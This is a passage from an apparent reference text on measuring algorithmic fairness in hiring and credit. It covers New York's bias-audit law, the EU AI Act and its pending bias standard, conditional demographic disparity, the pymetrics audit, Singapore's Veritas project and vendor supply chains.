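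The more a published ratio would help a claimant, the more reason the employer has to hide it. A legislature could bar claims based on published results. More employers would probably publish, but the statute would then require the kind of deference that Edelman criticised in judges. The federal government may be weakening this conflict in another way. If the EEOC withdraws its guidelines and stops pursuing disparate impact, a low ratio will be less dangerous to publish but also less useful to the people it concerns, who would have to rely on private lawsuits or the city's human rights commission.

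The audits may do some good inside firms even if no outsider reads them. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that clients went through "the stages of grief" when they saw their results, first claiming that they must have sent the wrong data and eventually accepting the findings. A company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for New York jobs. Nobody has measured whether applicants benefited from either change, and the human reviewers who replaced the software may have been no fairer.

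Some auditors have proposed looking at more than the ratio. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), most of them from the audit firm BABL AI, set out criteria they have used for Local Law 144. The auditor checks the impact analysis, including how the company chose its data and defined a favourable outcome. The company must also have made someone with the power to change the product responsible for the risk of bias, and it must have assessed the tool's risks. If the risk assessment found, for instance, that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor would know to examine who reaches that page, which the median score does not show.

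These criteria would catch problems that the city's metric misses. But a responsible officer, a list of duties and a completed risk assessment closely resemble the procedures that Edelman found courts accepted too easily. The auditor also mainly reviews evidence that the company supplies, though Lam and colleagues require auditors to verify it, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino would go further and have the regulator itself fully test a small random share of audited systems, running the software alongside its developers and auditors. The CFPB did something similar when its staff trained alternative credit models. Random tests would give the city its own results to compare with the published ones, and employers would not know in advance whose audits the city would check.

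## Whether a technical standard can settle which metric counts: the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lists the uses it treats as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and requires companies to look for bias in those systems. It names no fairness metric, whereas New York City wrote a formula into its rules but let employers decide whether the rules covered them. EU lawmakers left the technical detail to standards committees, which have not yet finished a standard on bias.

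Many people who would use such a standard want it to be specific. The computer scientists whom Fahimi and colleagues interviewed hoped for common ground, and several people in US lending wanted their regulator to publish a number. A company that follows an official standard can stop arguing about which metric is right, and in the EU it also gets some legal protection.

Critics reply that a standards committee is the wrong body to decide what counts as discrimination. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) predicted that neither the Act nor its standards would answer the hard legal and political questions. Davis and Schmidt (2025) write in *Standardised bias?* that the committee arguably lacks the legitimacy to answer those questions itself, but may never finish if it waits for groups with opposing interests to agree. They also warn that a standard that fits every kind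 of AI system may be too vague to help anyone, while a precise one may be wrong for many systems.

Both sides could be right, and much depends on what the law gives a firm in return for following the standard.

### What the Act requires on bias

The AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must then take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases, but the Act does not define bias.

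Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into the system as new inputs. This rule would cover a hiring tool that retrains every month on the candidates it recommended the month before.

Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, points out that these duties fit fairness metrics badly. Article 10 covers what goes into a model, whereas most fairness metrics measure its outputs. Article 15 covers outputs, but only for systems that keep learning. The vendor of the hypothetical interview software could have examined its data carefully and still produced software that selects 52% of group A and 38% of group B. Article 10 does not clearly require anyone to calculate that gap.

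The gap in the law is probably narrower than this suggests. Article 9 requires providers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. A provider probably cannot do this without looking at outputs. An annex to the Act also requires the technical documentation to include the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts". A provider therefore has to report some metric, but it can choose which.

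Some metrics can also be calculated from the training data. For a hiring tool, these data often consist of past decisions, so a provider can calculate selection rates and an impact ratio before training the model. Equal opportunity is harder to calculate at that stage because it requires a separate record of who was qualified, and past decisions are often the only record. If regulators read Article 10 narrowly, it may end up favouring metrics based on selection rates.

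The Act as passed in 2024 also lets providers process sensitive personal data, which EU data protection law normally restricts, to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. A European provider might therefore be able to calculate fairness metrics using people's actual ethnicity, where a US lender would estimate it from surnames and addresses. Meding thinks commentators often overlook this permission because they see the Act only as a burden.

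EU discrimination law is separate from the AI Act and much older. Its two categories, direct and indirect discrimination, correspond roughly to disparate treatment and disparate impact in US law, though a European claimant does not have to prove intent even for direct discrimination. A firm can defend a practice against a claim of indirect discrimination by showing a legitimate aim and appropriate means.

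Meding expects this older law to keep applying to whatever the AI Act doesn't regulate, including the outputs of most high-risk systems. The Act is largely a product safety law, so it makes the provider check a system before selling it, whereas discrimination law lets a person challenge a decision afterwards. Meding doubts that a provider's own tests can be enough, because the provider may not know how each customer will use the system.

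### How a standard acquires legal force

Since 1985, the EU has regulated products through legislation that sets out essential requirements and technical standards that fill in the details. Toys and medical devices are regulated this way. The European Commission explained how this works for AI in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

First, the Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard. For the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies, and their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the draft. The draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment and the national members vote. The Commission checks the final text against the law and, if the text passes, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. This makes the text a harmonised standard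 with legal effect. Any system that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means the system is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

A company can ignore the standard and find another way to show that it complies with the Act, but then it has to build the whole argument itself. Large firms with good lawyers may not mind this, but a small vendor probably would, so a voluntary standard can become close to compulsory in practice.

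The presumption extends only to the AI Act. If a harmonised standard required an impact ratio of at least 0.8 and a hiring tool scored 0.85, authorities would presume that the tool met that part of the Act, but a rejected applicant could still sue the employer for indirect discrimination. Edelman's work on US courts suggests a risk that judges would come to treat conformity with the standard as evidence that the employer treated people fairly, although the law does not require them to.

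The Commission's criteria make a bias standard difficult to write. It assesses drafts against a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests and avoid interpreting the law. If the bias standard names a metric and a threshold, its test will be reproducible, but the committee will have come close to deciding how much disparity the law allows. Leaving the metric to each provider avoids this but permits the kind of choice that the checklist is meant to rule out. When about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts in February 2025, they found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems.

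It is also unclear who would be answerable for the choice. The European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produce or how they produce it. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it accepted that it had a "central role" in overseeing the process, but maintained that it may not interfere with technical content as long as the standard fits the law. The disagreement between the two sides is more or less about whether the choice between demographic parity and equal opportunity is technical content or a question of law.

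If the Commission finds a finished standard inadequate, it can refuse to publish a reference to it and write its own "common specifications". Parliament and the member states can also object after publication. In early 2026 the Commission had no plans for common specifications, but it said it would reconsider if the standards proved unsatisfactory.

### What the bias documents fix

Two international documents on bias already exist, but neither settles which metric counts. ISO and the IEC published the first, technical report TR 24027, in 2021, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it unchanged (Smith, 2023, *Operationalising AI bias standards*). According to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), the report covers techniques for measuring and assessing bias at every stage of a system's life, from data collection to use. It includes several of the metrics defined at the start of this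 reference, including demographic parity and equalised odds. But a technical report only gives information, so a company that wants to know which metric to use will find only a list of options.

The other document, CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TS 12791:2024* (2024), describes techniques for reducing bias, once someone has found it, in machine learning systems that sort cases into categories or predict a number. It is meant for organisations of any type or size and does not set a maximum disparity. Davis and Schmidt write that this specification and a European report on data quality avoid the questions of what bias is and how much of it a company should remove. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of getting an international body to agree on something so political.

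International standards may not meet the AI Act's requirements. The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, a widely promoted standard for managing AI, could not serve as the Act's standard on quality management because its idea of risk differs from the Act's.

The most important European draft is prEN 18283, on managing bias in AI systems. JTC 21 is preparing it in response to the Commission's request for procedures to detect and address biases, including "potential for proxy discrimination". *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of the German standards body DIN, describes the draft's scope as "concepts, measures and requirements" for assessing and treating bias. The draft covers bias from choices about the algorithm as well as bias in the data, so it goes beyond the data that Article 10 mentions and could close some of the gap that Meding identified. Meding warns, however,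 that a standards committee has to stay within the law and cannot necessarily add tests that the Act leaves out.

The draft's scope includes bias that is unwanted by the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) "according to their specification of the AI system". The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) similarly describes the draft as addressing bias that they do not intend. This makes sense to an engineer, for whom a bias is a departure from what the system was supposed to do, but in discrimination law the company's intention matters much less. If an employer specifies that its software should prefer candidates without career breaks, the software is working as specified even if it rejects more women as a result. The full text may deal with such cases, but the scope suggests that companies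 will make some of the most important decisions themselves when they write the specification.

The committee's working drafts are confidential, so outsiders can judge the standard's scope but not its requirements, including whether it names a metric. The standard's timing is also uncertain. In February 2026 the drafters aimed to send the draft to the Commission by 15 June, before the public enquiry. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still listed the standard as under development in September. DIN dates an English version of the draft to November 2026, but its catalogue already gave that date in May, so it is probably a planned date and does not show that the enquiry has opened.

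### Why judges have avoided a fixed number

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell examined how European courts decide discrimination cases and found few rules that a programmer could turn into code. In a case of indirect discrimination, the court has to decide which groups to compare, how large the disadvantage must be, what evidence will prove it and whether the practice is justified, and the answers vary from case to case. In many cases the court had no statistics and relied on common sense about whom a practice would affect. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell regard this flexibility as a strength because it lets the law respond to new kinds of discrimination.

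A dispute over British employment law shows how hard it would be to replace a court's judgment with a threshold. In the 1980s, workers needed two years with the same employer before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. Two women who did not meet it brought a case, *Seymour-Smith*, which reached the EU's Court of Justice in 1999. The Court thought these figures did not appear to show a considerable difference, but said that a smaller gap could also count if it persisted for a long time, and left the decision to the British courts. The House of Lords later held, by a majority, that the gap was large enough to need justifying, and then accepted the government's justification.

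The ratio of the two percentages is 0.89, which passes the four-fifths rule but narrowly fails the 0.90 threshold that many US lenders use. Counting the people excluded instead gives 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men, so women were 38% more likely to lose the protection. A standards committee that wanted to set a threshold would have to choose among these calculations, which Europe's highest court declined to do.

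But companies cannot ask a judge before every release. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recognised this and proposed a metric of their own.

### Conditional demographic disparity

Their metric compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted. For women it is

$$\text{DD} = \frac{\text{women rejected}}{\text{everyone rejected}} - \frac{\text{women accepted}}{\text{everyone accepted}}$$

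This is called demographic disparity. A positive number means that women make up more of the rejected than of the accepted. The conditional version divides the applicants into subgroups, calculates the disparity in each, and takes an average weighted by size. With $n_i$ people in subgroup $i$ and $n$ people in total,

$$\text{CDD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i n_i \, \text{DD}_i$$

Suppose a university has two departments that each receive 100 applications.

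| | Men accepted | Women accepted | Women's share of the rejected | Women's share of the accepted | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department 1 | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Department 2 | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Whole university | 52 of 100 | 28 of 100 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Across the university, women are 60% of the rejected and only 35% of the accepted, a disparity of 0.25. The impact ratio is 0.28/0.52, or 0.54, which fails the four-fifths rule badly. But each department accepts men and women at the same rate, 60% in department 1 and 20% in department 2. Conditional on department, the disparity is zero. The overall gap exists because most women applied to the department that is harder to get into. (Statisticians know this pattern as Simpson's paradox, and the classic example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973.)

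Whether 0.25 or zero is the right answer depends on whether department is a legitimate condition. The argument for it is that applicants choose where to apply and neither department treats women worse. The argument against it is that the university's own decision about places produced the gap, and a metric that conditions on department cannot detect it. Department 1 has 60 places for its 100 applicants and department 2 has 20. If the university gave each department 40 places, and both remained as even-handed as before, it would accept 32 men and 8 women in department 1 and 8 men and 32 women in department 2. The total would be 40 men and 40 women, so the disparity would disappear without any conditioning.

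The European Court of Justice faced a similar question in *Bilka* (1986). A German department store had excluded most part-time staff from its pension scheme, and most of its part-timers were women. The court held that this could be indirect discrimination unless the store had an objective justification. A metric conditioned on working hours would have largely hidden the disparity, since the store treated men and women with the same hours alike. If the store could choose the condition, it could hide the disparity by choosing working hours, the basis for the exclusion that the women were challenging.

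Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell offered the metric as a common starting point for evidence, so that claimants, companies and courts could compare results measured the same way. They did not want companies to settle such questions alone, and left judges to decide which conditions were legitimate and how much disparity was too much. A court that received both figures for the university, 0.25 and zero, would at least know what it had to decide.

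Amazon included the metric in SageMaker Clarify, its monitoring product launched in December 2020. Customers can run it on the labels in their training data or on a model's predictions, so it suits both the data duties in Article 10 and the older law on outcomes. The metric's inventors designed it to inform a judge, but a customer can use it in Clarify without one, by naming the column that defines the subgroups. The software cannot determine whether department, job grade or working hours would be a legitimate condition in law, and the calculation does not prevent a customer from trying all three and reporting the smallest result.

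A threshold for this metric would also have a technical weakness, because the metric's value depends on how many people belong to the group. Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications, only 100 of them from women, and accepts the same percentages as the university overall, 52% of men and 28% of women. Women would then be 72 of the 984 people rejected and 28 of the 1,016 accepted, a disparity of 0.05. The impact ratio is still 0.54, and women's chances of acceptance are the same as at the university. Yet the employer would meet a standard that allowed a disparity of up to 0.1, although the university would not. For small minorities, which discrimination law exists partly to protect, a committee would need a different threshold or a different metric.

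### Who writes the standard

If a committee is to decide which metric counts, its membership matters. National standards bodies appoint the experts in JTC 21, and the public does not know who employs them. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that big technology companies prevail and that the Commission has not made CEN and CENELEC disclose whose interests the members represent.

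The Commission replied that a survey showed the opposite. According to its summary, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts. JTC 21's inclusiveness group ran the survey in spring 2025 and received 146 responses from 195 eligible participants. The 49 who did not reply could change the result. If 74 of the 146 respondents, just over half, came from outside industry, the share among all 195 could be anything from 38% to 63%. ETUC, which leads the inclusiveness group, acknowledges that the responses may not be fully representative. "Independents" could also include consultants with industry clients, and Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to name their clients.

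The Commission also defended industry's role by saying that companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. That is a fair reason for companies to help write a reproducible test, but a less convincing one for them to help decide how much disparity is acceptable. A vendor whose product passes equal opportunity but fails demographic parity has an obvious interest in the standard adopting equal opportunity.

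The number of experts a group has does not show how much influence it has. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that civil society groups struggled to take part because the work takes so much time, the process is complicated and opaque, and industry dominates. Since then, ANEC, which represents consumers, has placed experts in every working group, and Equinet, the network of Europe's equality bodies, also takes part. The EU helps to pay for some of this through annual operating grants, which average €1.37 million for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC but have to cover work on standards of every kind.

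JTC 21 has given the bias draft to its working group on "engineering aspects", while a different group handles "foundational and societal aspects". This suggests that the committee sees bias mainly as an engineering problem, though the division of labour need not determine the result. The Commission may have been worried about this too. According to Davis and Schmidt, its January 2025 draft update of the request told CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection.

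Outsiders cannot easily check how well this has worked, because the minutes are not public and a code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about who said what and whom the speaker works for. Even the Commission's officials, who attend as non-voting observers, can see only which national body appointed each expert.

In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest requires access to finished harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission argues that drafts and minutes are different because a text has no legal effect until its reference appears in the Official Journal. The European Ombudsman replied in a letter of April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also covers the drafting. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman,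 Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), but she cannot force it to comply.

The public enquiry is the main opportunity for everyone else to comment, and CEN and CENELEC have reduced what those comments can achieve. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional measure to speed up the AI standards. If the national members approve a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote and deal with comments in the next version. If the bias standard takes this route, it could acquire legal effect with a serious flaw in its metric, even if an equality body had pointed out the flaw during the enquiry.

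### What happens before December 2027

The standards are being rushed because they are far behind schedule. The Commission first requested them in May 2023, for delivery by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then another in August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the missing standards as one reason for Regulation 2026/1744, which amended the Act. The regulation postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety rules to August 2028.

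By October 2026 CEN and CENELEC had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management. It had failed its first public enquiry, which drew 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour. A standard on bias will probably be more controversial than the one on quality management, so it could easily be late again. The Commission has said it might issue guidance to fill gaps, but guidance does not carry a presumption of conformity.

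Companies will choose their metrics before the committee has finished. Firms that sell hiring or credit software in Europe have to prepare their documentation before the duties apply, and many will use the metrics already in their toolkits. Those choices may then influence the standard, because the Commission asked for standards that reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A committee that looks for the state of the art in 2027 may find mostly the metrics that vendors made convenient several years earlier. The Dutch insurer that hoped to steer the discussion about future law understood that early choices could have this influence.

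India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government body, took a more direct approach in 2023 when it published a voluntary standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. The assessor gauges the risk of bias, sets thresholds for the chosen metrics and tests the system against them. Buyers can then compare the results. The standard organises the choice of metrics and thresholds, but someone still has to make that choice for each system. The stakes are also lower than in Europe, because a good rating brings no presumption of conformity with a law like the AI Act.

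A European standard could draw on this without deciding what discrimination is. It could require a provider to record its choices before testing, which would make fairness hacking harder, and to report the unconditional result next to the conditional one. The university would have to publish both 0.25 and zero, and explain why it thought department was a legitimate condition. Such a standard might still fail the Commission's checklist, under which requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company. A rule about when a provider must record its choices is partly about the company's conduct. The committee could probably present the rule as part of the test method, but if the Commission insisted on a measurable property of the software, it would push the committee back towards a numerical requirement.

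## What project partners and buyers ask for

Companies that choose a fairness metric before the European standard is ready often do so because another organisation asked for one. A bank may want a particular number from a research project, an employer may ask software vendors how they test for bias, and a government department may write a requirement into a contract. Such requests can improve the work, since a vendor that wants the sale has to answer, but they can also distort it, because the organisation asking usually wants a number for its own protection.

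### Joint research in credit scoring

Credit agencies hold the records that fairness researchers need, so they have a lot of influence over what anyone can study. Miriam Fahimi, the first author of the interview study with ten computer scientists, did fieldwork at one agency from October 2021 to January 2023 on an EU-funded fellowship. The agency was assessing fairness in its scoring and trying to build it into its procedures. In *(Un)Folding Algorithmic Fairness*, Fahimi calls the agency CreditAI and does not name the metric it used.

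The agency had removed gender from its data in 2016. By the time of the fieldwork, staff were struggling to work out how gender related to the credit score, and Fahimi struggled to establish what gender fairness meant to them. Both the scoring model and the staff's idea of a good prediction had changed after the removal. Without gender data, an agency cannot easily calculate whether women get lower scores, even if a partner later asks it to.

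Some credit companies also contribute to papers about the rules. *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (Bringas Colmenarejo, Nannini and colleagues, 2022), a position paper on the draft EU AI Act, has eight authors, two of whom worked at SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau, as well as at a university. The paper doesn't recommend any metric, though the Dutch insurer that hoped to steer the discussion about future law might have used such a paper to promote its own. Like Meding, the paper criticises the rules for concentrating on datasets, and it cites evidence that industry had influenced the draft.

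The paper also makes arguments that a credit bureau would welcome, such as that a standard decision tree for choosing a metric could make audits cheaper. Its list of the draft's high-risk uses omits the category that includes credit scoring. This is probably an oversight, because the paper elsewhere describes lenders that gave women lower credit limits than comparable men, but a reader could miss that the draft covered SCHUFA's main business.

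Public funders shape projects too. In a chapter of *Algorithmic Regimes* (Jarke, Prietl and colleagues, 2024), Kinder-Kurlanda and Fahimi describe an EU-funded fairness project. Its participants negotiated the wording of the advertisement for doctoral posts, which promised methods for AI decisions "without bias". Kinder-Kurlanda and Fahimi argue that the wording made removing bias from a dataset seem a more obvious solution than asking who gains power from an algorithm.

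### The pymetrics audit

A vendor that pays for an audit can choose both the auditor and what the audit tests. In 2020 the hiring startup pymetrics asked a team at Northeastern University to check its claim that all its models met the four-fifths rule. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, reports the team's findings.

Applicants played twelve short games based on psychological experiments. The employer's best current staff in the same role, usually 50 to 100 people, had played them too, and a model identified applicants who played similarly. It placed each applicant in one of three tiers. By default, the top 30% were "highly recommended", the next 20% were "recommended" and the rest were not recommended.

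Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on past players who had stated their race and sex, typically more than 10,000 people with equal numbers from each category. A data scientist calculated the impact ratios for reaching the top tier and for reaching either of the top two. If any ratio was below 0.8, pymetrics looked for another combination of game features that passed. If it found none, it did not release a model.

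The academic auditors agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or the choice of groups, and not to test combinations such as Black women. pymetrics was interested in testing them, but US regulators did not treat these combinations as protected groups, and a vendor that chose a less accurate model to be fairer to them might have faced a legal dispute. Three years later, New York City's hiring law required impact ratios for race and sex combined. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) shows that pymetrics had its platform audited under that law.

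Within the agreed limits, the audit was thorough. The team read the source code, confirmed that it applied the rule correctly and found that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They then looked for ways a dishonest employer could get a biased model approved. For instance, an employer might have one person play the games 50 times and submit the results as 50 imaginary employees. The team could not get a biased model past the test without the software flagging it.

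The team found that a pymetrics data scientist could upload a model without testing it. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, and the team considered these safeguards reasonable. The team also found that some groups skipped more of the games than others. The company filled in the missing values with the median for all players, but more accurate methods made little difference to the impact ratios.

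The team had full data for only one client's model. That model passed at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile, so an employer that interviewed only the top 10% of applicants could not rely on the result. The team concluded that pymetrics had passed within the audit's stated limits.

The most important limit was that nobody tested whether the games were relevant to the job. Under the 1978 guidelines, employers generally have to prove that a selection test is job-related only if it has an adverse impact. A vendor whose models always pass the four-fifths rule therefore spares its customers that proof, which is probably much of why the metric appeals to them. A rejected applicant may care much more about whether a balloon game can predict how well someone sells insurance. *A Silicon Valley Love Triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2021) proposes audits that examine such assumptions.

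Buyers could also change the test. The auditors saw seven completed client projects, and for one of them the employer had asked for extensive changes to the adverse impact testing. Wilson and colleagues do not say whether the changes made the testing stricter or looser, and their conclusion covers only the standard version.

### Who paid, and who could say no

pymetrics paid the university $104,465 for the audit, according to Northeastern University's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement*. The auditors had considered working unpaid, but worried about setting a precedent that would exclude auditors without other income and exploit graduate students. Instead they took the money as a research grant, and received all of it before they delivered their findings, so pymetrics could not withhold payment over a bad result.

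The contract gave pymetrics 30 days to read the results before publication. The company could not edit them, but it could start fixing any problems and have the auditors describe the fixes. The lead auditor also had to promise not to work for a competitor. The public can read the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted report on Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits* page, which is far more than is public for most commissioned audits.

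Four of the published paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though those four did not write or change the methods and results. The auditors also assumed that the code and data they received were genuine, but got some assurance from watching an employee build and release a model. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* advises auditors not to assume good faith, and argues that an auditor who depends on clients for income will find it hard to be critical. But it rates this audit well above one that the consultancy ORCAA did for another hiring vendor, HireVue, and notes that the university team had other means of support.

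ORCAA examined one of HireVue's assessments without analysing its code or data. HireVue then issued a press release quoting ORCAA's finding that the software's predictions "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reports that critics called this a publicity stunt. HireVue replied that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single case and that the press release had stated this limit. Customers could not tell much from the word "audit", because it meant something different at each of the three hiring vendors described in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). One vendor used the word for checking a chatbot's vocabulary for offensive language.

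Companies can also decline to commission an audit. Cathy O'Neil, who founded ORCAA, told The Markup that they usually did so on the advice of lawyers, who feared the auditor would find a problem the company could not fix. If so, most existing audits come from vendors that expected to pass, and these audits probably make the market look better than it is.

pymetrics made good use of its result. Its co-founder Frida Polli cited the audit while welcoming New York's hiring law, in Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*. The company's marketing made a much broader claim. "Unlike humans, AI can be de-biased," pymetrics (2023) told customers in a white paper. Another firm, Harver, now sells what appears to be the same product, and Standard Chartered has posted BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) for it. The covering text says that the findings indicate compliance with the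 audit requirements, "ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased". New York's law sets no minimum impact ratio, so compliance with it cannot ensure anything of the kind.

### Singapore's Veritas consortium

Banks and insurers in Singapore worked with their regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, to establish how to measure fairness. In 2018, the regulator published its principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT), which are not legally binding. Under one principle, AI decisions should not systematically disadvantage people without justification. A bank cannot test whether it meets this principle until it decides which people to compare and what counts as a disadvantage.

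The authority announced the Veritas project the following year to help with this. Its members, which included banks, insurers and technology companies, tested their method on uses such as credit scoring and marketing. Firms using the method describe what their system is for and whom it could harm, check the data and model for bias, measure the disadvantage to each group, justify any use of personal characteristics, and plan how to monitor the system.

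Firms using the method can choose their own metric, but they must start from a written fairness objective and explain how the metric fits it. A free software toolkit followed in 2022. Its credit scoring example uses equal opportunity, a metric US lenders seldom test, with an 80% threshold like the four-fifths rule's.

Firms run the toolkit themselves and do not have to publish the results. A bank could complete all five parts and keep a model with a large disparity, as long as its own managers accepted the justification. But firms in Singapore could discuss what their regulator would accept with it before they built anything, while US lenders had to guess from past examinations. These discussions probably make it easier for a cautious bank to start measuring fairness. They also let the largest firms influence the method that smaller ones will later use.

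### Questionnaires, contracts and software built from parts

Large employers have tried to get better answers from vendors by all asking the same questions. In December 2021 the Data & Trust Alliance, a business group whose members include Walmart and IBM, released 55 questions for companies that sell hiring software, on topics such as training data, bias testing and monitoring. A vendor that might ignore one small customer has a good reason to prepare answers for several of the largest employers in the United States. But vendors answer the questions themselves and can report whichever metric their product passes.

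Buyers can use a contract to make a supplier's answers binding. The EU's community of public buyers has published model clauses for buying AI, which copy many of the AI Act's requirements, including the duty to examine data for possible bias. Like the Act, the clauses don't specify a fairness metric, so a city that wants a result it can enforce has to add one.

*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) explains why buyers of hiring software need to be more specific. One vendor may supply a parser that extracts information from CVs, another may supply a program that ranks the candidates, and the employer decides how many to interview. Each may use a different fairness metric. The paper reviews research and regulations and does not measure a real system, but a simple calculation shows how the problem can arise.

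Suppose 2,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for jobs at a large employer. The CV parser never uses an applicant's group, a policy known as fairness through unawareness, but it rejects CVs with career gaps, which are more common in group B. The ranking program satisfies demographic parity among the applicants who reach it, and the employer's final cut-off passes the four-fifths rule.

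| Stage | Fairness test | Group A left | Group B left | Impact ratio at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV parser | Ignores group | 1,800 | 1,500 | 0.83 |
| Ranking program | Demographic parity | 900 | 750 | 1.00 |
| Employer's cut-off | Four-fifths rule | 360 | 255 | 0.85 |
| Whole process | None | 360 | 255 | 0.71 |

The employer interviews 18% of group A and about 13% of group B. Each stage passes its own test and even has an impact ratio above 0.8, but the whole process fails the four-fifths rule. The reason is that the ratios multiply. If group A has the higher rate overall and $\text{IR}_k$ is group B's pass rate at stage $k$ divided by group A's, then

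$$\text{IR}_{\text{whole}} = \text{IR}_1 \times \text{IR}_2 \times \text{IR}_3 = 0.83 \times 1.00 \times 0.85 = 0.71$$

Two stages with ratios of 0.85 each would bring the total down to 0.72, but an employer that then checked each stage would find neither below 0.8.

Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that even if everyone cooperated, no single party could see enough to audit the whole system. This seems too pessimistic for selection rates. An employer that knows its applicants' groups can count how many in each group applied and how many got interviews without seeing any vendor's code, and counts after each stage would show where the gap opened. Finding out why the parser rejected more of group B, or whether those applicants were qualified, is much harder. Some employers cannot even make these counts, because a job platform holds the applicant data and has no obligation to share it.

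The vendor can also change the software after the sale. According to Sharma and Molamohammadi, contracts rarely require a product to stay as fair after an update as it was before. They recommend that vendors disclose at signing which metric each component uses and where it conflicts with others, and that the contract specify who must fix a disparity, how quickly and at whose expense. *A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence Fairness Reporting* (2022) proposes that companies disclose their metrics publicly or explain why they have not, so that investors can compare them too.

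### When the buyer is the US government

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. Vendors must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology that distorts AI. Agencies must write the requirement into their contracts, and if they cancel a contract because the vendor failed to comply, the vendor must pay for removing the model.

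In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued guidance telling agencies to ask vendors for documents such as a summary of the model and its limits, and for a way to report answers that break the neutrality rule. The guidance did not prescribe a metric, so vendors could choose how to measure neutrality.

Two laboratories published tests of political bias between the order and the guidance. In October 2025, OpenAI released *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs*. It gave its models about 500 prompts on 100 topics, some neutral and others politically slanted. Another model checked the answers for faults such as stating a political opinion or covering only one side. In November, Anthropic released *Measuring Political Bias in Claude*, which used pairs of requests from opposing political positions. A grader model checked whether Claude,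 Anthropic's model, had helped equally with both. Each laboratory paid for and ran its own test.

Neither laboratory presented its test as a response to the order, and both had other reasons to publish one. They have users of every political persuasion, and Anthropic wrote that it had been training its models to be even-handed since early 2024. The timing suggests that the order may have encouraged them to publish, but they might have done so anyway.

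These tests compare how a model treats political positions, whereas the metrics in hiring and lending, such as the impact ratio, compare how it treats groups of people. A model could write equally good essays for both parties and still rank CVs with an impact ratio of 0.71, which is below the four-fifths threshold the federal government set in 1978. The government now uses its contracts to ask about political bias, and a laboratory with limited time for bias testing may reasonably begin with the kind its largest customers ask about.

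### Who has the bargaining power

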